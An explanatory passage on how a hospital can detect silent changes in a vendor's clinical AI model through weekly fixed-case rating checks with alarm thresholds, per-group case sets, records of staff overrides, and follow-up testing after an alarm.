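Running a fixed set of cases every week and comparing the ratings with stored ones can detect many silent model changes. If 4% of ratings differ by chance, about eight of 200 will differ even when the model hasn't changed. Seventeen or more will differ by chance in only about one run in 300, so 17 is a reasonable alarm threshold. If a new model changes 12% of the ratings, the check will raise the alarm about 95% of the time.

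This check can miss a change that affects only a small group. If eight of the 200 cases involve an interpreter and all eight ratings change, the total will typically be about 16, just below the threshold. The hospital should therefore keep a separate set of cases, with its own threshold, for each group it is concerned about.

Staff decisions also provide evidence, and Nonalgorithmic recommends recording which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. In Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatments, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and clinician review raised that to 84%, so clinicians reversed the AI on more than half of the requests it had not approved. A hospital would have to break down its own reversals by patient group to find a gap between groups.

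After an alarm, the hospital should ask the vendor what changed. Nurses should set priorities without the tool until the hospital knows. If the base model is new, the company should repeat every test in the record, including the comparison with the unadapted model. It should also test whether the 600 added cases still help, because the new model may not share the old one's bias.
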